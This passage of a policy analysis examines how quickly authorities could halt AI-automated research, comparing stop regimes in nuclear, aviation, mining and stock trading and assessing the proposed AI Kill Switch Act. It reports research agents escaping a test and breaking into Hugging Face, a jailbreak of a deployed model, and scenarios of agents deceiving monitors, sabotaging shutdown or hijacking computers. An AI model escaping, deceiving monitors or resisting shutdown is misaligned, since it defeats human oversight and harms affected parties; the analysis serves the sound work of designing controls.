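If a developer halted because its AI agents might be deceiving it, the agents' safety results would be among the least reliable evidence it had. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms. Alignment means making AI pursue the goals people intend, and once people hand all of that work to an AI, building that AI is the last alignment work they do. Conitzer still thinks some help from capable AI is a good idea. The safety objection therefore holds for limited, checkable work by systems that people have reason to trust, and a halt could explicitly exempt that work.

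### A rival that carries on

A rival may continue its research even if the developer halts. Anthropic acknowledges that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This is mainly an argument against halting alone, but it may also mean that progress made during a delay does less lasting harm, because a rival might soon have produced the same results anyway.

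Suppose a rival is 90 days of progress behind the developer and also has a multiplier of 10. It would match the developer's extra results 12 days after the order. The developer reached them on day three, so the delay produced them only nine days early. But if the rival needed a year to catch up with a halted leader, as the AI Futures Project estimates for the leading country's closest competitor, the delay would produce them about a year early. The objection is therefore strong in a close race and weakens as the lead grows. Barnett and Scher suggest that if the United States were far ahead, it could pause first and use its lead to negotiate a wider halt.

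Conitzer uses game theory to show when "they will do it anyway" is a good reason to continue. In the simplest version, each of two players gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and each start does expected harm r to both. Suppose the other player has already decided to go ahead:

| | Stay out | Join in | Better to join when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms add up | −r | 1 − 2r | r is below 1 |
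| A second start adds no harm | −r | 1 − r | Always |

If r is 1.5 and the harms add up, joining a rival who goes ahead lowers the player's result from −1.5 to −2. If a second start adds no harm, perhaps because such systems either always end in catastrophe or never do, joining raises the result from −1.5 to −0.5. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. Even when joining is the better response, both players would do best if neither started, and at this level of risk neither would then gain by starting alone.

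The rival objection is weakest when both sides can agree to stop, but such an agreement makes shutdown delay more important. If two developers promise to stop at noon and one takes three days longer to do so, with a research multiplier of 10, it gains 30 days of progress on the other. The other developer may be unable to tell a slow shutdown from cheating, and has a reason to keep its own agents running until it can tell the difference.

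## Orders authorised in advance and effective at once

Step 5 of the argument is that people should make part of the decision to halt beforehand and that the order should take effect at once. The time this would save depends on where the delay is. A standing power to order a halt doesn't help if nobody has noticed the danger, and an order that takes effect at once saves little time if the developer then needs two days to find its running jobs.

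### Four features and the delay each one removes

Authorising an order in advance makes it faster to issue, because officials do not have to look for a legal basis or argue about whose decision it is during the emergency.

An order that takes effect immediately can be carried out without waiting for a hearing or appeal. An automatic trigger removes the time spent deciding on and issuing the order. A tested technical means of stopping, such as a central control that cuts off every research job, makes it faster to carry out the halt and confirm it.

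Suppose a laboratory has a progress multiplier of 10. Officials need 12 hours to decide on a halt and 4 hours to write the order. An appeal suspends the order for five days, and the developer takes 4 hours to stop its jobs. The table adds the features one at a time.

| Features in place | Time from knowing to stopping | Progress let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 hours | 58 days |
| Immediate effect | 20 hours | 8.3 days |
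| Also settled authority | 16 hours | 6.7 days |
| Also a tested means of stopping | About 12 hours | 5 days |
| Also an automatic trigger | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Immediate effect saves the most here only because the example assumes a long appeal. It would save nothing if the developer obeyed while objecting, as Anthropic did in June 2026. None of the four features helps people notice a danger sooner, unless someone builds new monitoring for the automatic trigger. If officials learned of the danger 15 days late, the progress in every row would grow by 150 days.

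An order can have one of these features without the others. US workplace-safety law settles who acts on an imminent danger, but an inspector who finds one cannot close the plant, as the legal scholar Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to close it. The order against Fable 5 bound Anthropic at once, although no law had settled when officials may take an AI model offline. In a chemical plant, sensors and valves shut the process down when a reading crosses a limit, without any legal order. OpenAI's Control Room is a fast technical means of stopping, but no public official has clear authority to order its use.

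Perez also looked at what is usually missing when AI systems do harm. Two language models classified about 1,400 cases from a public database of AI incidents, and Perez resolved the hardest disagreements. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases that Perez kept. In 632 of those, a stop would have been possible if someone had prepared for it. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126. But among systems that act with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 cases out of 35.

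These figures are a weak guide to research agents. Only 6 of the 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. The two models' judgments of whether a stop was feasible also matched in only about 60 percent of all cases. A developer that can already cut off a job in 35 seconds probably has more of the technology than these 30 cases suggest, so the remaining gap may be legal.

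### How other regimes stop dangerous activity

Four American regimes combine the features in different ways. They cover nuclear plants, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC); aircraft, under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA); mines; and share trading.

| Regime | Who acts | On what evidence | How fast | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately effective nuclear orders | The NRC | Adequate evidence of a hazard or violation | At once, if the order gives reasons | A challenge within 20 days |
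| Boeing 737 MAX grounding | The FAA's acting head | Similarities between two crashes | Three days after the second crash, then at once | A court petition within 60 days |
| Mine withdrawal orders | An inspector | An imminent danger | On the spot | An application for review within 30 days |
| Stock-market circuit breakers | Nobody, because a rule applies | A set fall in a share index | Within moments | Trading resumes by itself |

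The nuclear procedure is the most carefully worked out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a company to change or suspend its operations because of "potentially hazardous conditions", without waiting for an accident. The company normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing, but the NRC can make the order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or that a violation was wilful.

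The company can then ask a presiding officer to lift the immediate effect, but it must present evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff reply within five days and bear the burden of persuading the officer that adequate evidence supports the order. The officer may not suspend the order in the meantime. Even if the officer rules for the company, it must keep obeying the order until the Commission itself rules.

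The hearing on the order as a whole can take much longer. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) describes a January 2006 order that barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, from the industry for five years. The NRC's hearing board ruled in 2009, and the Commission affirmed the ruling in 2010, when the ban was in its fifth year. For a shorter order, a review this slow may come too late to matter.

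On paper, the FAA can act just as quickly. Once its head determines that an air safety emergency exists, they may issue orders that take effect immediately. The grounding order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relied on modest evidence. Two crashes had killed all 346 people on board. New information from the second wreck and refined satellite tracking indicated "some similarities" between the flights. The FAA said a shared cause was possible but did not claim to know what it was.

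The FAA already had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect, but it did so only on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reports that by then dozens of other countries had grounded their fleets, while the FAA had kept reaffirming that the aircraft was safe. The FAA was waiting for evidence, and it acted on the day the decisive information arrived. Because its authority was settled and the order took effect at once, the whole delay came from making the decision. At a multiplier of 10, AI research would make a month of progress in those three days.

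The grounding order also let aircraft already in flight complete their next planned landing, but they could not take off again. Airlines could apply for permits to fly empty planes to storage or repair. Perez notes that the FAA lifted the order only in November 2020. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* required operators to fix existing aircraft before flying them again, retrain pilots and carry out maintenance.

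Mine law gives the power to someone much closer to the danger, the inspector who finds it. Under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, the inspector decides how much of the mine an imminent danger affects and orders the operator to withdraw people from that area. The inspector must describe the danger and the area in a signed, written order, but doesn't need a court order. The operator has 30 days to ask an independent commission to review the order, but neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief. Miners' representatives can also seek review, including when an inspector lifts the order.

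The same statute has a slower procedure for conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but that nobody can fix with existing technology. The inspector gives notice, officials investigate, and anyone with an interest can ask for a public hearing before the Secretary of Labor decides whether to order people out. An AI agent breaking out of its test environment resembles an imminent danger, which a trained person on the spot could recognise. Judging that a laboratory's research as a whole has become too risky looks more like the slower kind of case, where people disagree about forecasts and have good reasons to want a hearing.

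Stock exchanges have gone furthest by making the decision automatic. Under rules they first adopted in 1988, trading in all US shares stops when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. According to the New York Stock Exchange's *MWCB FAQ*, a fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for at least 15 minutes, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of the day, and a fall of 20 percent stops trading until the next day. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the current version of the rules permanent.

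These rules stopped the market four times in March 2020. On March 16 the index had fallen 7 percent one second after trading opened, and reopening began exactly 15 minutes later. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) reports that trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped as intended, but that connected markets lagged. The futures exchange CME did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute after each halt, after hearing of it on a conference call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the reporting system after the halts.

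A one-minute gap would do little harm in AI research, since even at a multiplier of 30 it allows only half an hour of ordinary progress. The trigger is harder to copy. The S&P 500 is a single, continuously updated number that everyone accepts, whereas METR needed weeks to estimate Anthropic's acceleration and was still quite unsure of the result. An automatic trigger based on research speed would therefore be unreliable for now. A trigger based on a definite event, such as an agent crossing a security boundary, is more practical, although it would miss research that is dangerous only because it is fast.

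The exchanges also practise halting and resuming trading. Under the 2021 notice, designated firms would have to take part in at least one test a year and attest that they can receive, or have tried to receive, the halt and resume messages. The study behind the notice recommended a second, independent calculation of the index because the existing one was a single point of failure.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

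The closest American proposal for AI is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9917. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Lieu's text dated July 13 would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

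Within 90 days of the bill's enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, reducing its computing power or going back to an earlier version. The bill does not require anyone to test these controls. A company that discovered a technical defect would have 30 days to correct it before it counted as a violation, so a shutdown control could stay broken for a month without penalty.

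Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary could not issue one even if certain that an incident would happen the next day. This condition is stricter than the one for the NRC or a mine inspector, who can act on a danger that has not yet caused harm. The bill mentions "a credible risk of a covered incident" only as a guide to the technical controls that companies might have to maintain.

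An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline in hours for the stop itself. Once the company confirmed compliance, the Secretary would have to check it through an audit, data from the system or an on-site inspection, which is more than most laws on stop orders provide. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing.

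The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and failing to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. These periods would not add to the shutdown delay as long as the order stayed in force. Unlike the mine statute, however, the bill does not bar courts from granting temporary relief.

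The most serious delay comes before any order. A covered company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If the company kept its research running for all 15 days, it would make 75 days of progress at a multiplier of 5 and 450 days at a multiplier of 30. The company might report sooner, or the Secretary might hear from someone else, as happened when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in July. But although the bill would speed up an official's response, the official might still not know about the incident for two weeks.

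State laws have stricter reporting rules. Perez reports that California allows 15 days to report most serious incidents, while a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 allows 72 hours. Both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, neither law gives the official who receives the report any power to stop the model.

By early October the bill had one cosponsor, Representative Moran, and was still before a House subcommittee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Lieu will have to introduce it again.

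### Whether the bill would reach internal research

The bill covers a company that operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, offers "such technology" to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The words "such technology" can be read in two ways. A company could argue that the Secretary may act only on models that are on sale, which would exclude unreleased models. The government could reply that once a company sells one large model, the Secretary may act on any of its large models. The second reading fits the rest of the bill better, because the bill defines covered technology by computing cost alone and an incident can involve any covered technology. Under that reading, the Secretary could order OpenAI or Anthropic to shut down a large model that only its own staff and agents use.

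Even so, a developer that sold nothing would be exempt, however advanced its research. Any model that cost less than $100 million to develop would also be exempt, and such models can do useful research once a larger one is unavailable. The Secretary could narrow these gaps, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions every year and to consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in national security.

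The bill does not provide for updates to the definition of an incident, and this is where it fits internal research least well. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- an AI hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
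- a loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

All four have to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it does not define other structured testing. OpenAI could have argued that the exemption covered the attack on Hugging Face because it began during a test, and the government could have answered that the agents left the test when they broke into another company. The missing definition may be a larger problem for automated research, which consists mostly of experiments. A developer could describe much of what its agents do as structured testing, and a court might agree.

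A more basic limit is that every incident on the list involves misconduct, damage or resistance. Research agents that followed their instructions while working at 30 times the reference pace would cause no covered incident, even if their work was a week away from a model that nobody could control. The bill could help against a research agent that deceived its monitors, but it would not allow officials to order a halt because research was moving too fast for people to judge its dangers.

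Its list of actions also leaves out training. The list is not exhaustive, so an order might still cover a training run, but a company would have grounds to dispute that. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have explicitly required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training run and every derivative under their control.

### What other AI laws provide

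Perez judges any stopping regime by four questions: what can technically be stopped, who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The last question is especially awkward for internal research. Customers cannot see a research agent the way a railway passenger can see smoke in a carriage, so the developer may be the only party that knows anything about the research.

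Perez applied these questions to forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Three of these provide a way to stop a system in operation, while the other four apply to a service or its use. California's law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. None of the forty documents specifies when a stopped system may run again, and no law in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that an AI system needs.

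Article 93 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a power over frontier models. It allows the European Commission to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The measure is worded as a "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the power concerns a model's presence on the market, a developer could withdraw its model from every European customer and keep using it for research.

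Another article of the same act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to "a safe state". Only the user's staff may press it, and no public authority can order them to do so.

Korea's and Vietnam's laws reach further in some respects. The head of any central government agency in Korea can require developers to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the developer has good cause to refuse. This power could conceivably cover internal systems. But many agencies can act and none is clearly responsible, so each could wait for another. Vietnam's law lets the competent agency require a temporary suspension after a serious incident, so, like the American bill, it applies only after something has gone wrong.

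The United States has no comparable federal power. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to new frontier models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order does not allow anyone to stop a model, and the section that sets up the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. The order gives AI security tasks to five officials without naming a lead. Perez observes that none of them was involved when the government acted against Fable a week later.

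The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, is also voluntary. It recommends internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no provision for halting an AI system, though an outside auditor might shorten detection delay by finding a problem the company had missed or played down.

Some company policies address development. OpenAI's policy commits the company to "halt further development" of a model at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level, and nobody outside the company can enforce the commitment. Perez found that none of the frontier developers' policies provides for halting a model already running.

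### What an order for fast internal research would need

Research can continue through a partial stop, so an order aimed at internal research would have to specify the activity to be stopped rather than particular models or products. It could cover all use of AI for AI research and development, with listed exceptions for work such as serving customers and monitoring the developer's own systems. The developer would need to tag its jobs as covered or exempt before any emergency, because sorting them during one could take longer than stopping them.

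The conditions for an order could follow mine law and separate urgent cases from arguable ones. For a definite event, such as agents escaping their environment or disabling a monitor, an official could order an immediate stop on evidence that harm is imminent. A wider judgement that research has become too fast or too dangerous would go through a slower procedure. An official could also order a brief stop while officials and the developer argued about a longer one. OpenAI applies the same idea internally with its rule of pausing when nobody can prove an alarm false within 30 minutes.

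Someone also has to be close enough to the work to know when to order a stop. Perez recounts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work inside the laboratories, and that the leaders of three rival companies backed the plan the same day. With legal power to order a stop, these evaluators would resemble mine inspectors. Without it, they would have to persuade an official elsewhere who would be seeing the evidence for the first time.

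The time limits should depend on the expected speed of research. If the aim is to allow no more than seven days' worth of progress at the normal pace, then at a multiplier of 10 everything from the first warning to the last stopped job has to fit into 17 hours. The developer might have 4 hours to report, the official 10 to decide, and the developer one more to stop its jobs, leaving two to find any it had missed. At a multiplier of 30 the total would be 5.6 hours, and a 4-hour reporting period would use most of it. The official would then need direct access to the developer's alerts, or the stop would have to start automatically.

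The order should state what may finish, as the aviation order did. A training run can save its current state and stop, so it does not need time to finish the way a flight needs time to land. If the order let runs finish, a developer could complete the model that had caused the alarm. The order should also require the developer to preserve weights, code and logs under seal. It should name who decides when research may resume and on what evidence. Perez recommends that emergency orders expire quickly unless officials renew them.

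The shutdown mechanism has to work without the agents' cooperation. Perez argues that it should be independent of the system it stops, and that it must verify both the identity and the authority of anyone sending a stop command. Otherwise an outsider who imitated an official could shut down a laboratory. Perez would also let the government give orders to companies that supply computing power. For a developer that rents its chips, this would provide a second way to stop work if its own controls failed or its managers refused.

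Finally, the law could require regular drills, as the stock exchanges do. A drill on part of a laboratory's research would show how long its jobs take to stop and whether any copy of a model keeps running, like the one OpenAI missed in July.

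## Mistaken halts, abuse, and slowing research instead

Anything that speeds up justified halts also speeds up mistaken ones, and a mistaken halt loses more progress when research is fast. If a laboratory with a multiplier of 10 stops research for three days over a false alarm, it loses 30 days of progress, as much as a three-day shutdown delay would allow. That progress might have been valuable, since Fist and Khan expect advances in AI to bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. Faster research therefore does not clearly favour stopping before investigating.

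### Stopping before or after the review

A simple model shows how far the two effects cancel out. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

An alarm goes off at a laboratory and is real with probability p. Someone must review it, and the review takes equally long whether or not the research stops first. If the research continues and the alarm is real, each day of progress at the reference pace does harm h. If the research stops and the alarm is false, each day of forgone progress loses a benefit of c. The stop also causes other losses of k per calendar day, such as idle staff and disrupted work.

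For each day of review, continuing has an expected cost of p × h × m, where m is the progress multiplier. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (c × m + k). Halting first is better when

p ÷ (1 − p) > c ÷ h + k ÷ (h × m)

Suppose a day of dangerous progress does ten times as much harm as a day of safe progress does good (h = 10c), and the other losses from a stop equal the good done by five days of safe progress (k = 5c).

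| Progress multiplier | Probability that justifies halting first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% |

Faster research lowers the probability of danger needed to justify a halt, because the possible harm grows while the losses from a halt, other than forgone progress, stay the same. But the value of the forgone progress grows as fast as the harm, so the required probability never falls below about 9 percent. Most of the drop occurs by a multiplier of 10. Someone who would not halt research over a 5 percent chance of danger today should not do so at any speed, unless they change their mind about how bad the danger is.

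People disagree widely about how the harm from dangerous progress compares with the good from safe progress. If the harm is twice as large, the floor is 33 percent, and if it is a hundred times as large, the floor is 1 percent. So two officials could agree about the multiplier and the evidence and still disagree about the halt.

The floor also depends on how one values lost time. In a race, a laboratory that stops for three days at a multiplier of 10 loses 30 days' worth of its lead. But a cure it would have found anyway arrives three days late, whatever the multiplier. If lateness is the only harm, the harm from a false alarm no longer grows with research speed. The floor then disappears, and the faster research goes, the less evidence is needed to justify a halt. Much of the case against quick halts therefore depends on competition.

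### Harm that comes all at once

The results change if the harm comes from crossing a threshold. Suppose a real alarm means that a disastrous ability lies somewhere in the next 90 days of progress, that the harm from reaching it equals the benefit of 900 days of safe progress, and that the review takes three days. The table compares this case with one where the threshold is known to be exactly 20 days of progress away.

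| Progress multiplier | Threshold anywhere in the next 90 days | Threshold exactly 20 days away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | No reason to halt first |
| 10 | 13% | 5% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 26% | 26% |

At a multiplier of 30, the research would cover all 90 days during the review and certainly cross the threshold. A higher multiplier cannot make that outcome worse, but it makes a false alarm more harmful, so the required probability rises back to 26 percent at a multiplier of 100.

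When the threshold is known to be 20 days away, a slow laboratory can finish its review in time and gains nothing by halting first. At a multiplier of 10, the laboratory would reach the threshold in two days, before the review is finished, and a 5 percent chance is enough to justify a halt. A review that took less than two days would make the halt unnecessary, so faster reviews can replace halts in some cases.

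### Anthropic's objection to the June order

In the model, whoever orders the halt wants to know whether the alarm is real. But an official might also want to punish a company or help its rivals. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 raised suspicions of such motives, although it stopped a product and not research.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Shortly before the order, Amodei had called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a power to block models that independent testing finds unacceptably risky. The power would cover only hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Perez recounts that after the order, Anthropic asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

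The order did badly by that standard. Perez notes that the government never published it and disclosed no specific national-security finding. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had mentioned a threat when they made their demand by phone but had given no details. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had only asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

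A company also cannot respond to evidence it has not seen. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a much better reason to act quickly than Amazon's findings alone. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion, and its basis remained unclear.

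White House adviser David Sacks said that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that they then issued the order reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself. There had been hours of calls, but the officials on them both made the accusation and decided the case, and they did not publish their reasons.

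Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Sacks denied that the designation was connected to the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme hawkishness. The published facts fit either explanation, and there would be less doubt if the order had included reasons.

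Access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak. The government can argue that its order produced the fix, and Anthropic can argue that it could have made the fix without withdrawing the model. At a multiplier of 10, a research halt of the same length, about 18 days, would forgo six months of progress.

Nolan also quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that the order could make laboratories less open with the government. If he is right, a quick, unexplained halt would lengthen detection delay the next time.

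### False alarms and deliberate ones

Perez uses escalators to show that a stop button can fail in two ways. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. The man later died. Any of the riders could have pressed the button. But because anyone can press it, someone can also press it without cause, and the sudden stop can injure riders.

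A quick preliminary check helps with honest false alarms. If only 5 percent of a monitor's alarms are real, then at a multiplier of 10, that is too few to justify stopping research for a three-day review. But if a half-hour check clears four-fifths of the false alarms and none of the real ones, 21 percent of the remaining alarms are real, which is enough to justify stopping. Research that continues during the check makes only five hours' worth of ordinary progress. OpenAI's half-hour limit for proving an alarm false works in much the same way.

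Deliberate false alarms are harder to deal with because the rule for halting affects how many there are. Suppose a laboratory has ten alarms a year, two of them real. If rivals learn that a report can stop the laboratory for days, and they send in twenty false ones, the share of real alarms falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent. Halting first is then no longer worthwhile at any speed. The reward for sabotage also grows with the multiplier. None of the published accounts shows that Amazon or the other companies that called officials in June acted in bad faith, but a company that wanted to hurt a competitor could make the same call.

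An outsider could set off an automatic trigger without a call, by tricking a research agent into crossing a security boundary. That could stop the whole laboratory, or happen so often that the staff turned the trigger off. Officials could reduce the risk by checking the developer's logs before ordering anything longer than a brief stop. A law could also punish knowingly false reports, though it would do little against a foreign state.

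An abrupt stop can do damage even when the alarm is real. Perez contrasts the escalator with the process plant, where operators must shut things down in sequence. A research laboratory has some of the same problem. An agent cut off halfway through changing shared code may leave it broken, and a training run that stops without saving loses its latest work. The greatest danger arises if the laboratory's defences run on the same models as its research. Halting every model would then disable the monitors and make the weights easier to steal, so security work needs an exemption tested beforehand.

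### Making a mistaken halt cheaper

An order that expires after 72 hours limits the loss from a mistake. But investigations often take longer than that, as the 18 days of the Fable case suggest, and officials may renew orders routinely. Each renewal should therefore require better evidence than the last. Reasonable suspicion might justify the first three days, and a written finding the next two weeks. A developer might try to wait out the order by answering questions slowly, so refusing to cooperate should itself be a ground for renewal.

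Slowing research is a milder option than stopping it. Suppose an official can cut the pace to a tenth, and that this avoids the other harms of a stop. With the earlier numbers and a multiplier of 10, research should continue unchanged if the chance of real danger is below 9 percent, slow to a tenth between 9 and 38 percent, and stop completely above 38 percent. At a multiplier of 100, a complete stop is better above 13 percent, because a tenth of that pace is still dangerous. Slowing research is also the wrong response to agents that are breaking into other systems, since a tenth of them could continue.

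A review after the halt cannot recover the lost time, but officials are likely to take more care if they know that someone will read their reasons. This only works if they write the reasons down when they act. The reviewer should also be someone other than the official who ordered the halt, but the AI Kill Switch Act would send a company back to that official first. A judge with a security clearance could examine any secret evidence.

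Compensating companies for mistaken halts would give them less reason to resist, although money would not restore a lost lead over a competitor. Compensation would also be expensive, because justified halts will often turn out to be false alarms. If a 13 percent chance of danger is enough to justify a halt, about seven in eight halts ordered at that level of risk will be false alarms. Penalising officials for every false alarm would therefore lead to too few halts. The state could pay a company's direct costs without anyone admitting fault, except where the company's own concealment had caused the alarm.

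Drills lower the other costs of a stop. In the model, if drills cut these costs from 5c to 2c per day, the required probability would fall from 38 to 23 percent at a multiplier of 1, but only from 13 to 11 percent at a multiplier of 10. At high multipliers, drills are more useful for finding out what an abrupt stop would break than for lowering the required probability.

### Matching research speed to stopping time

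If nobody can shorten the delay enough, the other way to limit progress during it is to lower the multiplier. Railways face a similar choice. A train travels some distance before its brakes take hold, and then further while it slows down. If the braking force is constant, the distance it travels while slowing grows with the square of its speed. Signals therefore have to give the driver enough room to stop, and a train with poor brakes has to run more slowly. Perez notes that as early as 1893, Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control the train's speed.

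For AI research, the rule for the longest tolerable delay can be turned round to give the highest safe speed:

highest tolerable multiplier = progress limit ÷ time from danger to completed stop

| Time from danger to completed stop | Limit of 7 days' progress | Limit of 90 days' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 19 | 240 |
| 26 hours | 6.5 | 83 |
| 3 days | 2.3 | 30 |
| 12 days | 0.6 | 7.5 |

If a danger goes unnoticed for most of twelve days, keeping to the seven-day limit would mean doing research more slowly than people could without any AI. In that case, improving detection makes more sense.

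A speed limit also reduces progress every day, while a halt does so only when it happens. A laboratory that could run at a multiplier of 10 but is limited to 5 loses about 1,800 days of progress a year. It would lose 300 days from ten mistaken three-day halts, so occasional false alarms set research back much less. But a speed limit works before anyone has noticed a danger, and it needs no judgement in an emergency.

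Nobody can measure the speed of AI research directly. Fist and Khan note that in August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmark index showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own results suggested a new and faster trend. Most proposals therefore limit something easier to measure, such as chips, waiting time or the age of the models doing the research.

### Amodei's checkpoints and waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for improving AI models more slowly so that work on their risks could keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also shown what misaligned agents could do together, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

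The essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Its plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

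Perez describes part of the proposal as "coordinated capability checkpoints". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, one of them would block the training or deployment of models that reach set levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security. Such a checkpoint could stop a model before anyone discovers a danger, but somebody would have to measure the model's abilities correctly and decide how much safety is enough.

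Another principle is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that finished a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Parekh reports that it still allows safety and security work.

A waiting period gives people time to find problems before the new model starts doing research. A fourteen-day wait is slightly longer than OpenAI took in July to notice that its agents were back on the internet. But a waiting period would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because that happened during testing. Older models would also continue the research during the wait.

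The resulting slowdown is probably modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models a 60-to-90-day wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. This wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if it stayed in force throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

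Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, and nothing happens during the 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay is 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, and compares its plan to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

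### The AI Futures Project's options

A month before Amodei's first essay, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had set out four measures, which it calls tentative:

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Gains most of its time early, when the danger is lower |
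| Older models only | AI research may use only models trained at least 9 months ago | Auditors must recognise what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per month | Depends on subjective estimates |

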